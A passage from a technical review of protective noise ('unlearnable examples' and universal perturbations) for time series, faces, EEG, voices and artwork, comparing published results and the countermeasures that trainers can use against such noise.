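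Noise linked to the label can easily bring accuracy below 50%. With two classes, raising the loss always pushes a series towards the other class, and a new network then learns that class's features under the wrong label. However, a network that learns something more complicated than a threshold could fall below 50% for other reasons, and the BirdChicken test set is very small, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

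### Accuracy far below chance

The new noise brings accuracy even further below chance. At full coverage, the network trained on BirdChicken classified 8.8% of clean test series correctly. Because there are only two classes, swapping all its predictions would give 91.2%, close to the 96.0% from clean training. A network that had learned nothing about birds and chickens would score around 50% with or without the swap.

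The next table applies the same rule to all three two-class datasets in the previous table. Each entry is the higher of the reported accuracy and the accuracy after swapping, in per cent.

| Dataset | Clean | Masking, 50% | UAP, 50% | New noise, 50% | New noise, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BirdChicken | 96.0 | 80.9 | 60.9 (swapped) | 87.9 (swapped) | 91.2 (swapped) |
| ECG | 87.4 | 74.2 | 79.8 (swapped) | 94.4 (swapped) | 97.4 (swapped) |
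| NetFlow | 89.4 | 78.5 | 83.3 (swapped) | 96.8 (swapped) | 98.1 (swapped) |

This measure reverses the ranking. The UAP protects all three datasets better than the new noise does at the same coverage, and masking protects two of them better than either. Increasing the new noise's coverage weakens its protection because the network's errors become more consistent.

Someone who trained on the protected data could easily discover the trick with just a few clean, labeled series and no retraining. On 20 such series from BirdChicken, the network would get about 18 wrong.

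The claim of protection is much stronger for datasets with many classes, because a wrong answer reveals less about the right one. On ArabicDigits at full coverage, the network was right 2.1% of the time. Rejecting its answer and guessing among the other nine digits would be right about 10.9% of the time, hardly better than the 10% expected from chance. Swapping would help more if the network consistently mistook each digit for one particular other digit, but the paper doesn't break down the errors.

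The usual definitions don't rule out this problem. Jiang and colleagues define unlearnable examples as ones that leave a network no better than random guessing on ordinary test data. The survey by Li and colleagues requires accuracy far below that of a network trained on clean data, and the one by Zhang and colleagues requires poor generalization to clean test data. An accuracy of 8.8% on two balanced classes satisfies all three. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* acknowledges that researchers haven't yet agreed on how to evaluate unlearnability. For two balanced classes, the target should be 50%, and results should count as worse the further they are from it in either direction.

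Such low accuracy also doesn't fit the usual account of error-minimizing noise, which Zhang, Ma and colleagues restate in *Unlearnable Clusters*. Noise that merely removes the need to learn should keep a two-class network near 50%, and only noise that teaches the wrong features should make it consistently wrong. The loss-matching objective may be partly responsible, because it raises the loss of a surrogate that already classifies well. But it stops raising the loss once it matches that of a missing segment, which should leave the surrogate undecided rather than wrong.

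The swapped accuracies for ECG and NetFlow are even stranger because they are higher than the clean ones. With the swap, a network trained on fully protected NetFlow data would score 98.1%, compared with 89.4% for one trained on the original data. The noise comes from a surrogate trained on the same kind of data, so it is hard to see how it could help a new network separate the classes better. The possible mix-up of network types doesn't explain this, since the recurrent network in the 2022 paper scored 88.6% on clean NetFlow data. The figures may not be ordinary accuracies on clean data, or there may be an error somewhere. Until someone repeats the experiment, they are weak evidence for the exact size of any of these effects.

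### Generative models and later methods

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether their noise stops networks from learning to generate time series. They trained two types of generative model, RGAN and Quant GAN, on the first class of each of eight datasets. They added noise to half of the series in that class, covering each of those completely. They then trained classifiers on the generated series and tested them on real ones.

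The classifiers' accuracy averaged 70.7% for RGAN and 73.9% for Quant GAN when the generator trained on clean data, and 6.8% and 7.3% when it trained on data with the noise. The test had no UAP baseline, so it doesn't show how the two kinds of noise compare.

Such a complete collapse is surprising because half of the series in the class were clean. On images, classifiers kept around 90% accuracy when only half of their training data was protected. Generative models may be more fragile, but the test is also hard to interpret because the researchers trained the generators on only one class, and the paper doesn't explain where the classifiers' examples of the other classes came from.

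No one appears to have independently replicated either test. Li and colleagues describe the method in their 2025 survey, under the name UE4TS, but don't repeat the experiments. The survey lists 21 methods for protecting images from classifiers but only six for time series of any kind, including audio.

One of those, PosCUDA, protects audio without a surrogate. It blurs short patches of each recording with a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies. Each class has its own filter and its own patch positions, set by a private key. A network learns to recognise the class from where the blur occurs, but clean recordings have no blur. PosCUDA deliberately ties the positions to the labels, whereas Jiang and colleagues chose theirs at random.

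Two other methods in the survey target generative models, as the second test by Jiang and colleagues did. POP adds error-minimizing noise to speech so that a text-to-speech model can't learn to imitate the speaker. HarmonyCloak does something similar for instrumental music. A model that composes music learns by predicting each value from the ones before it. HarmonyCloak alters those earlier values so that the prediction error is already close to zero, which leaves the model little to learn about the musician's style.

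## One perturbation per person: faces, voices and brain signals

Jiang and colleagues computed separate noise for every time series, and most methods for protecting photographs also compute new noise for each photo. This is a burden for anyone who posts often. Zhong and Deng (2022), in *OPOM*, timed three such methods on photos of faces. The methods took 1.65 to 3.50 seconds per photo on a graphics card and 6.69 to 41.20 seconds without one. A one-minute video at 25 frames a second has 1,500 frames, so even the fastest method would need about 41 minutes on a graphics card. If a person has one perturbation for all their pictures, protecting a new picture only requires adding that perturbation to it, which a phone can do in real time.

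A per-person pattern is universal over one person's data but differs from person to person. Its effect on training depends on what the model is learning to predict. If the model predicts who someone is, each person is a class and the patterns are class-wise noise. If it predicts something else, such as which movement a person is imagining, each person's pattern appears on examples of every class.

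The perturbations also differ in purpose. The face masks below are meant to fool already trained recognisers, the noise for voices and brain signals to spoil training, and the noise for artwork to spoil the fine-tuning of image generators. Zhang and colleagues' survey treats recognition, training and image generation as separate research areas with different measures of success.

### Face masks against finished recognisers

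A face recogniser turns a photo into a list of numbers, called features, which are similar for photos of the same person. To identify a new photo, it looks for the closest features in a gallery of labelled photos. The people in the gallery may not have appeared in the recogniser's training data, so a mask has to change the photo's features rather than push the photo out of a known class.

Zhong and Deng adapted the UAP to this task as a baseline. They used up to ten photos of a person to compute one pattern that moves the features of each photo as far as possible from their original position. Their own method, OPOM ("one person one mask"), moves the features away from the person's convex hull, which consists of all weighted averages of the features of that person's clean photos. Suppose two photos of someone have features at 0 and 2 on a line. A mask that moves the first photo's features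 to 2 moves them far, but a recogniser will now match that photo with the second. This move does not increase the distance that OPOM maximises, because 2 is still in the hull, the segment from 0 to 2.

The researchers tested 500 ordinary people and 500 celebrities, with more than 10,000 photos of other people in the gallery. They masked only the new photos because they assumed that recognition services already hold clean ones. A mask succeeds when the gallery photo closest to the masked photo shows someone else. The table shows success rates averaged over six recognisers for masks computed on one surrogate with an L∞ cap of 8.

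| Pattern | Computed from | Ordinary people | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAP that over-activates the network's layers | one person's photos | 1.9% | 5.7% |
| UAP made by a generator network | everyone's photos | 43.4% | 46.9% |
| UAP that moves features | everyone's photos | 46.0% | 50.4% |
| UAP that moves features | one person's photos | 71.1% | 51.3% |
| OPOM | one person's photos | 76.5% | 59.2% |

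OPOM is also a UAP for one person, so the bottom two rows differ only in the objective. The two rows above OPOM differ only in whose photos were used to compute the pattern. Personalizing the pattern gained 25 points for ordinary people but only 1 for celebrities. With the other two surrogates, it gained 17 and 25 points for ordinary people and 1 and 8 for celebrities. The gains may be smaller for celebrities because their photos vary more. Zhong and Deng found that masks tend to fail on photos whose pose or lighting differs greatly from those used to compute them.

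The improvement from the convex hull is also less robust than it appears in the table. With two standard techniques for better transfer added to both methods, OPOM's lead over the personal UAP shrank from 5.4 points to 1.4 for ordinary people and from 7.8 to 3.8 for celebrities. Computing the plain UAP with these techniques therefore gives much of the gain that seemed to come from a better description of the person.

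A separate mask for each photo still protects better than one mask per person. *AdvCloak* (2023) reports average success rates of 89.15% and 89.59% for two per-photo methods, 73.35% for a person-specific method, and 27.55% for a single mask for everyone. The person-specific mask took 0.05 seconds to make and needed no further computation for new photos, while the per-photo methods took 1.65 and 2.35 seconds per photo.

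Later work tries to make personal masks more practical. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) generates a small, varied set of synthetic faces from one photo and computes the mask on those, so the user doesn't have to supply ten photos. *Personalized Privacy Protection Mask Against Unauthorized Facial Recognition* (Chow, Hu and colleagues, 2024) also uses the mask as a key, so that a service with the user's permission can undo the protection.

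### When the mask becomes a name tag

All of these success rates assume that the gallery contains only unmasked photos. If someone uploads a masked photo of themselves and a friend tags it with their name, the gallery gains a labelled photo with the mask. The next masked photo then shares both a face and a pattern with it. Zhong and Deng tested this case for ordinary people, and OPOM's average success rate fell from 76.5% to 17.5%.

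They then computed several masks for each person, pushing photos with different masks away from one another and from the person's clean photos. With five masks, the success rate was 79.4% when the gallery photo was masked and 65.2% when it was clean. With ten masks, the rates were 78.0% and 54.4%. Using more masks therefore weakens protection against services that already hold clean photos. Extra masks also only postpone the problem, because each mask stops being useful once a labelled photo carries it.

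The mask has become a shortcut, like class-wise noise in training. A shortcut in training data can protect people as long as later recordings lack the pattern, but in recognition it reveals who they are.

### Hiding who produced a brain signal

Public EEG datasets often label which recordings came from the same person, so a network can learn to identify people from them. Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *User Identity Protection in EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces*, tried to make identity unlearnable while keeping the recordings useful for their original task. Their user-wise method gives each user u one pattern δ_u, found on a trained surrogate by minimizing the average of

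‖C(x + δ_u) − C(x)‖² + β · L(D, x + δ_u, u) + γ · ‖δ_u‖₂.

C is a task classifier and D is an identity classifier. The first term keeps the task output nearly unchanged, the second makes the correct user easy to predict from the noisy signal, and the third keeps the pattern small. This is error-minimizing noise with users as the classes. The researchers compared it with sample-wise noise but did not include a UAP baseline.

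Averaged over seven datasets and three networks, identification accuracy fell from 70.01% to 21.36% with sample-wise noise and 19.64% with user-wise noise. Task accuracy fell from 64.67% to 62.11% and 62.35%, respectively. On average, then, using one pattern per user seems to lose nothing. But user-wise noise did better only on the three datasets with the fewest users (8, 9 and 14), while sample-wise noise did better on the four with 16 to 292. The sample-wise noise also had a hard cap of 0.01, whereas the user-wise noise had only the penalty on its length.

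A year after the journal version of that paper, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), from the same laboratory, reported a more basic problem in *User-wise Perturbations for User Identity Protection in EEG-Based BCIs*: the earlier experiments had altered the test recordings as well as the training recordings. They repeated the user-wise method with clean test recordings, on three datasets and three networks. Identification accuracy still fell from 87.93% to 18.54% in one of the nine cases and from 99.02% to 71.77% in another, but it changed by less than eight points in the other seven. It is unclear exactly how Meng and colleagues altered the test recordings, since a test recording with the same pattern as its user's training recordings should be easier to identify, not harder. Meng and colleagues even suggest using the patterns as features for identification.

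Chen and colleagues designed four new kinds of user-wise noise and tested them on clean recordings. The first is a random pattern for each user. The second is a square wave that encodes a random number for each user, with a different strength at each electrode. The third, an error-minimizing pattern, is optimized to lower the loss of an identity classifier while the noisy signal is cut into segments and shuffled, so that the pattern doesn't depend on exact timing. The fourth, an error-maximizing pattern, raises the loss of three trained classifiers. The table averages results over six datasets and three networks.

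| Noise on the training recordings | Identification accuracy | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.35% | 68.99% |
| Random | 12.58% | 67.94% |
| Square wave | 11.13% | 67.35% |
| Error-minimizing | 9.14% | 67.76% |
| Error-maximizing | 10.96% | 67.82% |

Guessing would average about 7% accuracy. The noise also worked on older methods that classify hand-designed features. For example, it cut the identification accuracy of linear discriminant analysis from 72.95% to between 7.30% and 8.32%.

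The paper has no baseline called a UAP, but its error-maximizing pattern is effectively a class-wise UAP, computed on trained classifiers with users as the classes. It beats a random pattern by less than two points, though the comparison slightly favours the random pattern, which had a higher cap on four of the six datasets. Even so, how the pattern is computed matters little here, as it did for class-wise noise on images.

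This noise is fairly strong. Chen and colleagues capped it at 0.3 to 1.0 times the standard deviation of a user's signal. A uniform random pattern gives an SNR of about 11 dB at a cap of 0.5 and about 5 dB at a cap of 1.0, compared with 23 dB for the earlier example of a sine wave under Jiang and colleagues' 5% cap.

The task column is therefore the more interesting one for the question of shared noise. The patterns are loud but carry no information about the task label, and training on them lowered task accuracy by only one to two points. Jiang and colleagues reported a far larger drop for a much quieter UAP. The cases differ in that nobody optimized these patterns to disrupt the task, and a network may learn to ignore 9 to 109 patterns more easily than a single one. Still, the result strengthens the suspicion that the UAP in the 2024 time-series experiment was linked to the labels.

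Hiding identity from a network that will see clean recordings is also only half of the problem. Muhaimin and Nagarajan (2026), in *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG*, consider a data owner who protects every session before releasing it. Someone then trains on one protected session and tries to link another to the same person. A fixed additive pattern would be a poor choice here, because it would appear in both sessions, like the mask in the gallery. (They describe the experiments by Meng and colleagues as using clean test data, which conflicts with the account by Chen and colleagues.)

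Their solution reuses one transformation per person rather than one pattern. It works on a trial's covariance matrix, which records how strongly the signals at each pair of electrodes vary together. The transformation moves each person's average matrix close to the group average, then makes the spread around that average more alike across people. The owner fits it on one session and applies it unchanged to later ones. The accuracy of the best of five identification methods fell from 90.8% to 15.6% on a dataset of nine people, where guessing gives 11.1%, and from 90.8% to 9.9% on a dataset of 54, where guessing gives 1.85%. Task accuracy fell by 7.0 and 2.1 points, respectively. The researchers didn't test a UAP or any other additive noise under the same conditions.

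### One clip per speaker

*HiddenSpeaker* (Zhang and Huang, 2024) applies error-minimizing noise to speaker verification, which means deciding whether two recordings come from the same voice. It adds the noise to the training data, unlike the attacks on speaker recognition described earlier. It keeps the surrogate's parameters fixed and changes only the noise, which avoids the repeated training in Huang's method. It caps the noise at 0.005 per value and adds terms to the loss that keep the altered audio close to the original in frequencies and intelligibility. Those terms raised the SNR from about 22 dB to between 26 and 27 dB.

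A verification system accepts two recordings as the same speaker if their similarity exceeds a threshold. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects pairs at the same rate. Guessing gives 50%. Training the ECAPA-TDNN network on VoxCeleb1, a collection of celebrities' speech, gave an equal error rate of 4.83% with clean recordings, 5.26% with random noise and 24.92% with sample-wise error-minimizing noise.

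For the speaker-wise version, Zhang and Huang computed noise on one clip from each of 1,211 speakers and added it to all of that speaker's recordings. The equal error rate was still at least 20%. The exact drop in error rate from sample-wise noise is unclear, because they report it as about 1.2 points but give two figures for speaker-wise noise, 20.014% and 25.332%. The lower figure is probably the best value during training, which would make the drop nearly five points.

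The time saved is large in either case. Sample-wise noise for all 148,641 recordings took about 183 minutes, or roughly 70 milliseconds per recording. At that rate, 1,211 clips would take less than a minute and a half.

The experiment had no UAP baseline, and its random noise doesn't appear to have been one fixed pattern per speaker. Such a pattern would be the most useful comparison, given how well fixed patterns worked on images and EEG. Zhang and Huang also cut every recording at a fixed position, which keeps the pattern aligned with the speech. They protected every speaker in the training set, so the experiment measures damage to the whole system. A single user who protects only their own voice might get a different result.

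### Stored patterns against image generators

Someone can imitate an illustrator by fine-tuning an image generator on a handful of the illustrator's pictures. *Nearly Zero-Cost Protection Against Mimicry by Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) introduces FastProtect, which protects against this with patterns computed in advance. The paper uses a plain UAP as one of its baselines.

These generators use an encoder to compress each picture into a latent code, and the rest of the model learns to produce such codes. Fine-tuning usually leaves the encoder unchanged. FastProtect computes noise that moves a picture's latent code towards that of an unrelated target image, so the generator learns from misleading codes. The noise disrupts training by fooling an encoder that is already trained, which makes a UAP a more natural baseline here than for a classifier trained from scratch.

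The researchers measured protection with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of images. A higher FID means a worse imitation. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.5 with LoRA, which needs little compute because it trains only a small set of added parameters.

| Noise on the pictures | FID |
|---|---|
| Computed for each picture (PhotoGuard) | 227.6 |
| Plain UAP | 207.6 |
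| Average of four patterns plus a common one | 214.5 |
| One of four patterns plus a common one | 225.9 |
| The same, with a loss on more of the encoder's layers | 234.6 |
| The same, with a choice of three target images | 238.8 |

The plain UAP was about as visible as the per-picture noise but protected less. FastProtect recovers the difference by sorting pictures into four groups with similar latent codes and storing one pattern for each group. A picture x in group k becomes x + δ + Δₖ, where δ is common to all groups and δ and Δₖ may each use half of the cap. Each of the three target images needs five patterns, so FastProtect stores 15 in total. It groups pictures by appearance rather than by artist, so one artist's pictures may carry different patterns, and two artists may share one.

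The paper attributes the UAP's weakness partly to the limited capacity of a single pattern, and cites the third row as evidence that more patterns help even without the grouping. But an average of four fixed patterns plus a fifth is itself one fixed pattern, under the same cap as the UAP. The gain from 207.6 to 214.5 must therefore come from how the researchers optimized it, or from chance. A better-optimized UAP could evidently have reached at least 214.5, so about a third of its apparent deficit against per-picture noise is not due to its being universal. The rise from 214.5 to 225.9 is better evidence for matching patterns to pictures.

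FastProtect takes about 12 hours to compute one set of patterns on a high-end graphics card, but this is done only once for all users. Protecting a picture of 512 by 512 pixels then takes 0.04 seconds on such a card or 2.9 seconds on a laptop processor. PhotoGuard, the fastest of the six methods it was compared with, takes 7 seconds on the card and 370 on the laptop. Most of FastProtect's time per picture goes to choosing the pattern and weakening it where people would notice it.

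That weakening complicates the comparison, because when every method had a cap of 8, FastProtect protected less than PhotoGuard on all four kinds of picture. Its FID was 308.9 on faces, against PhotoGuard's 371.1, and 220.3 on cartoons, against 227.6. Its changes were also less visible than PhotoGuard's on all four. In the main comparison, the researchers adjusted the strength of each method until all protected about equally well. FastProtect's changes were then the least visible on objects, faces and cartoons, and the second least visible on paintings.

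## Whether shared noise survives countermeasures and pretrained models

Most of the results so far come from training a new network on protected data as though it were ordinary data. A company that scrapes images in bulk may well know that some owners add noise, and can then try to measure the noise, remove it, or start from a network pretrained on photographs. The experiments below test class-wise and sample-wise noise against such countermeasures. None adds one pattern to every image, so they are only indirect evidence about a UAP in the strict sense.

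### Estimating a pattern by averaging

A repeated pattern gives itself away in an average. Suppose all images of a class carry the same pattern δ. Each protected image is then μ + rᵢ + δ, where μ is the average clean image of the class and rᵢ is whatever makes this photograph different from that average. The mean of n protected images is

μ + δ + (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n.

If the differences are independent and have standard deviation σ at some pixel, the mean of n of them has standard deviation σ/√n. If σ is 60 on the 0 to 255 scale and the pattern changes the pixel by 8, the random part is much larger than the pattern in a single image. Averaging 100 images reduces the random part to 6, and averaging the 5,000 training images of a CIFAR-10 class reduces it to 0.85, about a ninth of the pattern.

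This leaves the pattern plus the class mean. The trainer then subtracts the average of m clean images of the same class, which gives δ with an error of σ·√(1/n + 1/m). With 5,000 protected images, the error is about 6.1 for 100 clean images and 2.1 for 1,000. If the errors are roughly normal, 100 clean images give the correct sign of the change at about 91% of pixels, and 1,000 give it at nearly all of them.

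A pattern shared by all classes is even easier to estimate, because the trainer can average the whole dataset without using labels, as long as the clean images show a similar mix of subjects. One leaked original may also be enough, since subtracting it from its protected version gives the pattern, except at pixels clipped to black or white. The trainer can then subtract that pattern from every other image, which would not work with sample-wise noise because each image has its own.

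Averaging works less well on sample-wise noise. Independent changes of +8 or −8 average to a magnitude of about 0.8 over 100 images. But real sample-wise noise isn't fully independent. Yu and colleagues used linear classifiers to recognise a class from its noise, so an average could still reveal whatever the noise of a class has in common.

A single audio recording can be enough to recover the shared noise. A 200-millisecond pattern on a loop repeats 300 times in a minute. If someone cuts a one-minute recording into 200-millisecond pieces and averages them, the speech shrinks by a factor of about √300 ≈ 17 while the pattern stays the same size. Speech with a typical value of 0.1 falls to about 0.006, below a pattern of size 0.01. Speech averages to about zero, so they don't need to subtract a class mean or have clean recordings.

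### Adversarial training

Adversarial training also lets a trainer weaken a shortcut without estimating it. It adds a new perturbation to each image, kept within a small radius, which makes the shortcut less effective. The loss of a network that relies on the shortcut then probably stays high enough for the network to keep learning from the photographs.

Liu, Xu and colleagues measured how large the radius has to be in *Stable Unlearnable Example* (2024). They protected CIFAR-10 with several kinds of noise, all capped at 8/255, and trained ResNet-18 networks on it. The colour blocks are the surrogate-free noise of Yu and colleagues. The table gives clean test accuracy in per cent.

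| Noise on the training images | Ordinary training | Radius 1/255 | Radius 2/255 | Radius 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.66 | 93.74 | 92.37 | 89.51 |
| Colour blocks | 11.63 | 91.71 | 90.42 | 87.26 |
| Error-maximizing, targeted | 22.51 | 92.16 | 90.53 | 88.02 |
| Error-minimizing | 13.20 | 22.08 | 71.43 | 88.62 |
| Robust error-minimizing | 15.18 | 14.28 | 25.41 | 48.16 |
| Stable error-minimizing | 13.0 | 12.16 | 11.49 | 31.92 |

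The smallest radius recovers almost all the accuracy lost to the colour blocks and the error-maximizing noise, leaving it less than three points below that of ordinary training on clean images. Error-minimizing noise needs a larger radius, so the trainer loses more accuracy.

The methods in the last two rows were designed to withstand this countermeasure. Robust error-minimizing noise uses adversarial perturbations both in training the surrogate and in computing the noise. Liu and colleagues found that they help only in training the surrogate. A network trained adversarially on the images reached 46.72% accuracy when the perturbations were used in both steps, 37.90% when they were used only in training the surrogate, and 88.28% when they were used only in computing the noise. Their stable version uses random perturbations instead of adversarial ones to compute the noise, which lowered accuracy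 to 30.26% and cut computing time from 22 hours to 6.

Both replies assume that the trainer's radius is no larger than the cap on the noise. Their results also depend on the network. With a DenseNet-121, accuracy was 77.85% with the stable noise and 83.27% with clean data.

Whether class-wise noise survives adversarial training depends on the method. In a later comparison, *FUSE*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that adversarial training raised accuracy on class-wise error-minimizing noise to 84.80%, about the same as the 84.99% it gives on clean images. Accuracy reached only 10.80% on their own noise, which they also classify as class-wise, and 11.08% on the one-pixel shortcut, another class-wise method. The one-pixel shortcut strongly changes a single pixel, and adversarial training with small changes per pixel can't hide a change that large.

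### Filters, compression and projection

A low-pass filter keeps gradual changes across an image and removes rapid ones from pixel to pixel. JPEG compression has a similar effect because it stores fine detail coarsely. Cai and colleagues report that such simple processing undoes much of the protection from earlier methods, and they attribute this to those methods concentrating their noise in high frequencies.

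FUSE is designed to spread its effect over all frequencies. A generator network produces noise for the training images, and a surrogate model classifies the noisy images. At each step, the method deletes a random band of frequencies from these images and updates the generator to keep the surrogate's loss low on what remains. A second loss term favors noise whose energy is evenly spread, and a third encourages the surrogate's predictions on the low frequencies to agree with its predictions on the high ones. Accuracy after low-pass filtering was 57.35% without the random deletions and 10.13% with the full method.

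The comparison is useful because Cai and colleagues say which methods are class-wise. "Certified" noise comes with a mathematical bound on accuracy, discussed below. All figures are clean test accuracies of ResNet-18 in per cent. The researchers applied JPEG and the low-pass filter together.

| Noise | Form | CIFAR-10, untouched | CIFAR-10, filtered | CIFAR-10, filter and JPEG at quality 50 | CIFAR-100, filtered |
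|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.66 | 90.41 | 86.09 | 63.20 |
| Error-minimizing | class-wise | 16.42 | 23.56 | 69.07 | 28.64 |
| Colour blocks | class-wise | 13.54 | 54.16 | 76.57 | 28.25 |
| Certified | class-wise | 10.62 | 23.60 | 31.73 | 56.23 |
| FUSE | class-wise | 9.41 | 10.13 | 25.41 | 4.45 |
| Transferable | sample-wise | 10.03 | 52.16 | 56.25 | 58.64 |
| Game-theoretic | sample-wise | 13.25 | 41.97 | 71.26 | 37.54 |

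Neither class-wise nor sample-wise noise is consistently more robust. On filtered CIFAR-10 images, two of the three older class-wise methods protect better than both sample-wise ones, but the colour blocks do worst of all. The certified noise does well on CIFAR-10 but almost fails on CIFAR-100. FUSE is clearly the strongest in the table, although the paper overstates its results under JPEG by describing them as near random guessing. At quality 10, which visibly damages the photographs, accuracy was 54.56% on FUSE images, compared with 82.24% on clean images.

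In the untouched column, the figures for error-minimizing noise and colour blocks may not be new measurements, because they match to the decimal those that Huang's and Yu's teams originally published. Elsewhere the paper gives 10.16% for error-minimizing noise.

Orthogonal projection goes after the link between noise and label directly. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues proposed it in their 2023 study of unlearnable datasets. The trainer fits a linear classifier to the protected images, which tends to pick up the noise because the noise predicts the labels so easily. The classifier has one weight vector per class. The trainer then removes from every image its component along those vectors:

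x′ = x − QQᵀx,

where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the same directions as the weights. With a single direction (0.6, 0.8) and an image (10, 5), the component has length 10, and the projection leaves (4, −3). For CIFAR-10 this removes at most ten of the 3,072 dimensions, so most of each photograph survives.

In the tests by Cai and colleagues, accuracy with projection was 90.16% on clean data. Projection raised accuracy to 87.99% on colour blocks, 87.94% on the one-pixel shortcut and 65.17% on error-minimizing noise. Accuracy was 13.03% on autoregressive noise, which a linear classifier can hardly learn. The tests didn't include the two sample-wise methods in the table above, so they don't show whether projection works better against one form of noise.

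FUSE images gave only 10.50% after projection, which is puzzling. If every image of a class carried exactly the same pattern, a linear classifier should find most of it. The classifier's weight vectors may point in somewhat different directions from the patterns, so that projection leaves enough of the patterns to keep the result low. The noise could also vary more within a class than "class-wise" suggests, since the generator takes each image as its input. Averaging the noise over a class would distinguish these two explanations.

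### Strong augmentation

Augmentation means altering training images at random, usually to make a network less dependent on details. Cutout covers a patch of the image, CutMix replaces a patch with one from another image, and Mixup blends two images and their labels. In the same study, these three raised accuracy on class-wise error-minimizing noise only to between 20.63% and 32.83%, and accuracy on FUSE stayed below 15%. But CutMix raised accuracy from 15.56% to 76.40% on the one-pixel shortcut, which adversarial training had failed to counter. An owner's noise has to withstand every countermeasure, because a trainer can compare them on a small set of clean images and needs only one that works.

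UEraser (2023) combines three stronger operations: warping the image's colours with random textures, shuffling the colour channels, and applying a general-purpose random augmentation. Early in training, it makes several versions of each image and trains on the one with the highest loss, on the theory that a higher loss probably means the shortcut has been damaged.

Dang, Sura and Xiong (2026), in *A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets*, use gradient ascent to choose the operations instead. They train a surrogate on protected images until it relies on the shortcut. They then learn a weight for each of up to 18 operations to raise the surrogate's loss, penalizing changes that would destroy the image's content. They use the learned mixture to train a new network on UEraser's schedule.

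On error-minimizing noise, a ResNet-18 reached 80.0% with the learned mixture and 77.29% with operations drawn at random from the same set. On two other network types, the learned and random versions performed almost equally. The mixture learned on error-minimizing noise transferred badly to autoregressive noise, where it gave 22.10%, while random operations gave 48.01%.

UEraser's fixed operations gave accuracies from 83.88% to 90.21% on the six protected datasets. They beat both alternatives on five datasets, while random operations did slightly better on the sixth, at 90.44% against 89.66%. This result is more useful to a trainer who doesn't know what kind of noise an image carries. The experiment doesn't separate class-wise from sample-wise noise, so it doesn't show whether shared patterns survive these operations.

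### Networks that already know what a dog looks like

Many people build classifiers by fine-tuning a network pretrained on a large public collection on their own data. *When Priors Backfire* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested protective noise against this practice by fine-tuning all layers of a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. The network reached 84.10% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, about ten points lower than usual for a network trained from scratch, so the fine-tuning settings were probably not the best available. In the table below, the form listed for each older method comes from Cai and colleagues' classification.

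| Noise | Form | New network | Pretrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing | class-wise | 16.42% | 61.82% |
| Colour blocks | class-wise | 13.54% | 54.20% |
| Transferable | sample-wise | 10.67% | 82.72% |
| Game-theoretic | sample-wise | 13.25% | 23.17% |
| BAIT | class-wise | 10.18% | 14.40% |

A pretrained network already has features for fur, wheels and wings, so a shortcut is no longer so much easier to learn than what the photographs show. When the researchers replaced pretrained layers one after another with untrained ones, the noise gradually regained its effect. Computing the older kinds of noise on a pretrained surrogate did little to restore their effect. For error-minimizing noise, accuracy fell only from 61.82% to 59.84%.

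BAIT, the researchers' own method, alternates between two steps:

1. Train a pretrained surrogate on images of each class i that carry the class's pattern δᵢ, with the correct label i.
2. Put the pattern δⱼ of a different class on images of class i, and change δⱼ so that the surrogate answers j.

Step 2 first uses the wrong class that the surrogate most easily confuses with the right one, then a random wrong class, and finally the class least similar to the right one. Accuracy was 23.68% with the first stage alone and 14.40% with all three.

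Step 2 alone would produce a targeted UAP. BAIT then adds that pattern to images that really belong to class j. The pattern agrees with the label, as loss-lowering noise does, but it was also optimized to make the network predict class j on images of other classes, whereas ordinary class-wise error-minimizing noise is optimized only on images of its own class. Of the methods here, BAIT comes closest to using universal perturbations as protection, and it holds up well against fine-tuning. Its six baselines don't include targeted UAPs computed on a finished network, so the benefit of continuing to train the surrogate hasn't been measured.

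BAIT also remained effective after moderate JPEG compression, with 17.12% accuracy at quality 50. At quality 10, accuracy rose to 68.08%, close to the 73.95% for clean images with the same compression. As with the 2021 noise, leaving some images clean largely defeats BAIT.

A trainer can weaken the protection by freezing a pretrained model's early layers during fine-tuning. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* with a pretrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With autoregressive noise, accuracy was 12.41% when the last two of the network's four blocks were frozen and 79.27% when the first two were frozen. With error-minimizing noise, the figures were 43.15% and 64.93%.

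Wang and colleagues found that the early layers of the frozen network produced nearly identical output for clean and noisy images. They argue that these layers, having learned from natural photographs, respond mainly to low frequencies and filter out noise that is stronger at middle and high frequencies. Noise computed on a particular set of pretrained weights held accuracy to 28% against those weights, but accuracy was 45% or higher with other weights, and a data owner rarely knows which weights someone else will use.

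Shallow Semantic Camouflage trains the surrogate with a penalty that encourages channels in its early layers to respond together in the same patterns as in a frozen pretrained network. The noise then has to work through early layers that behave like pretrained ones. When an ImageNet network with its first layers frozen was trained on CIFAR-10 with this noise, its accuracy was 32.96%, compared with 65.19% for error-minimizing noise and 46.88% for the best older method. Accuracy with the new noise rose to 47.17% when the researchers pretrained the network with extra classifiers attached to its early layers to make those layers more selective. The study tested only sample-wise noise, not class-wise or shared patterns.

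If frequency were the whole explanation, FUSE should pass through frozen layers easily. Cai and colleagues tested FUSE on CLIP, a network pretrained to match images with captions, by fine-tuning only the last part of its image encoder on CIFAR-10. Accuracy was 79.21% before fine-tuning, 90.52% after fine-tuning on clean images and 86.24% after fine-tuning on FUSE images. Training on the protected images therefore still improved accuracy by seven points. Older methods had even less effect, leaving accuracy at most 0.89 points below clean fine-tuning.

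A UAP might get through frozen layers more easily than error-minimizing noise, because it is designed to change the predictions of a network that has already been trained. That may not be enough to protect the data, since the trainable layers would receive the same disturbance with every image and might learn to ignore it.

### Data with more than one use

Data owners seldom know what others will train a network to do. In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) trained networks on Taskonomy, a collection of indoor images labelled for many tasks. The networks learned four tasks at once: recognising the type of scene, finding keypoints, estimating depth, and dividing the image into regions. Existing protective noise, all of it sample-wise except the one-pixel shortcut, did little harm to the networks' performance.

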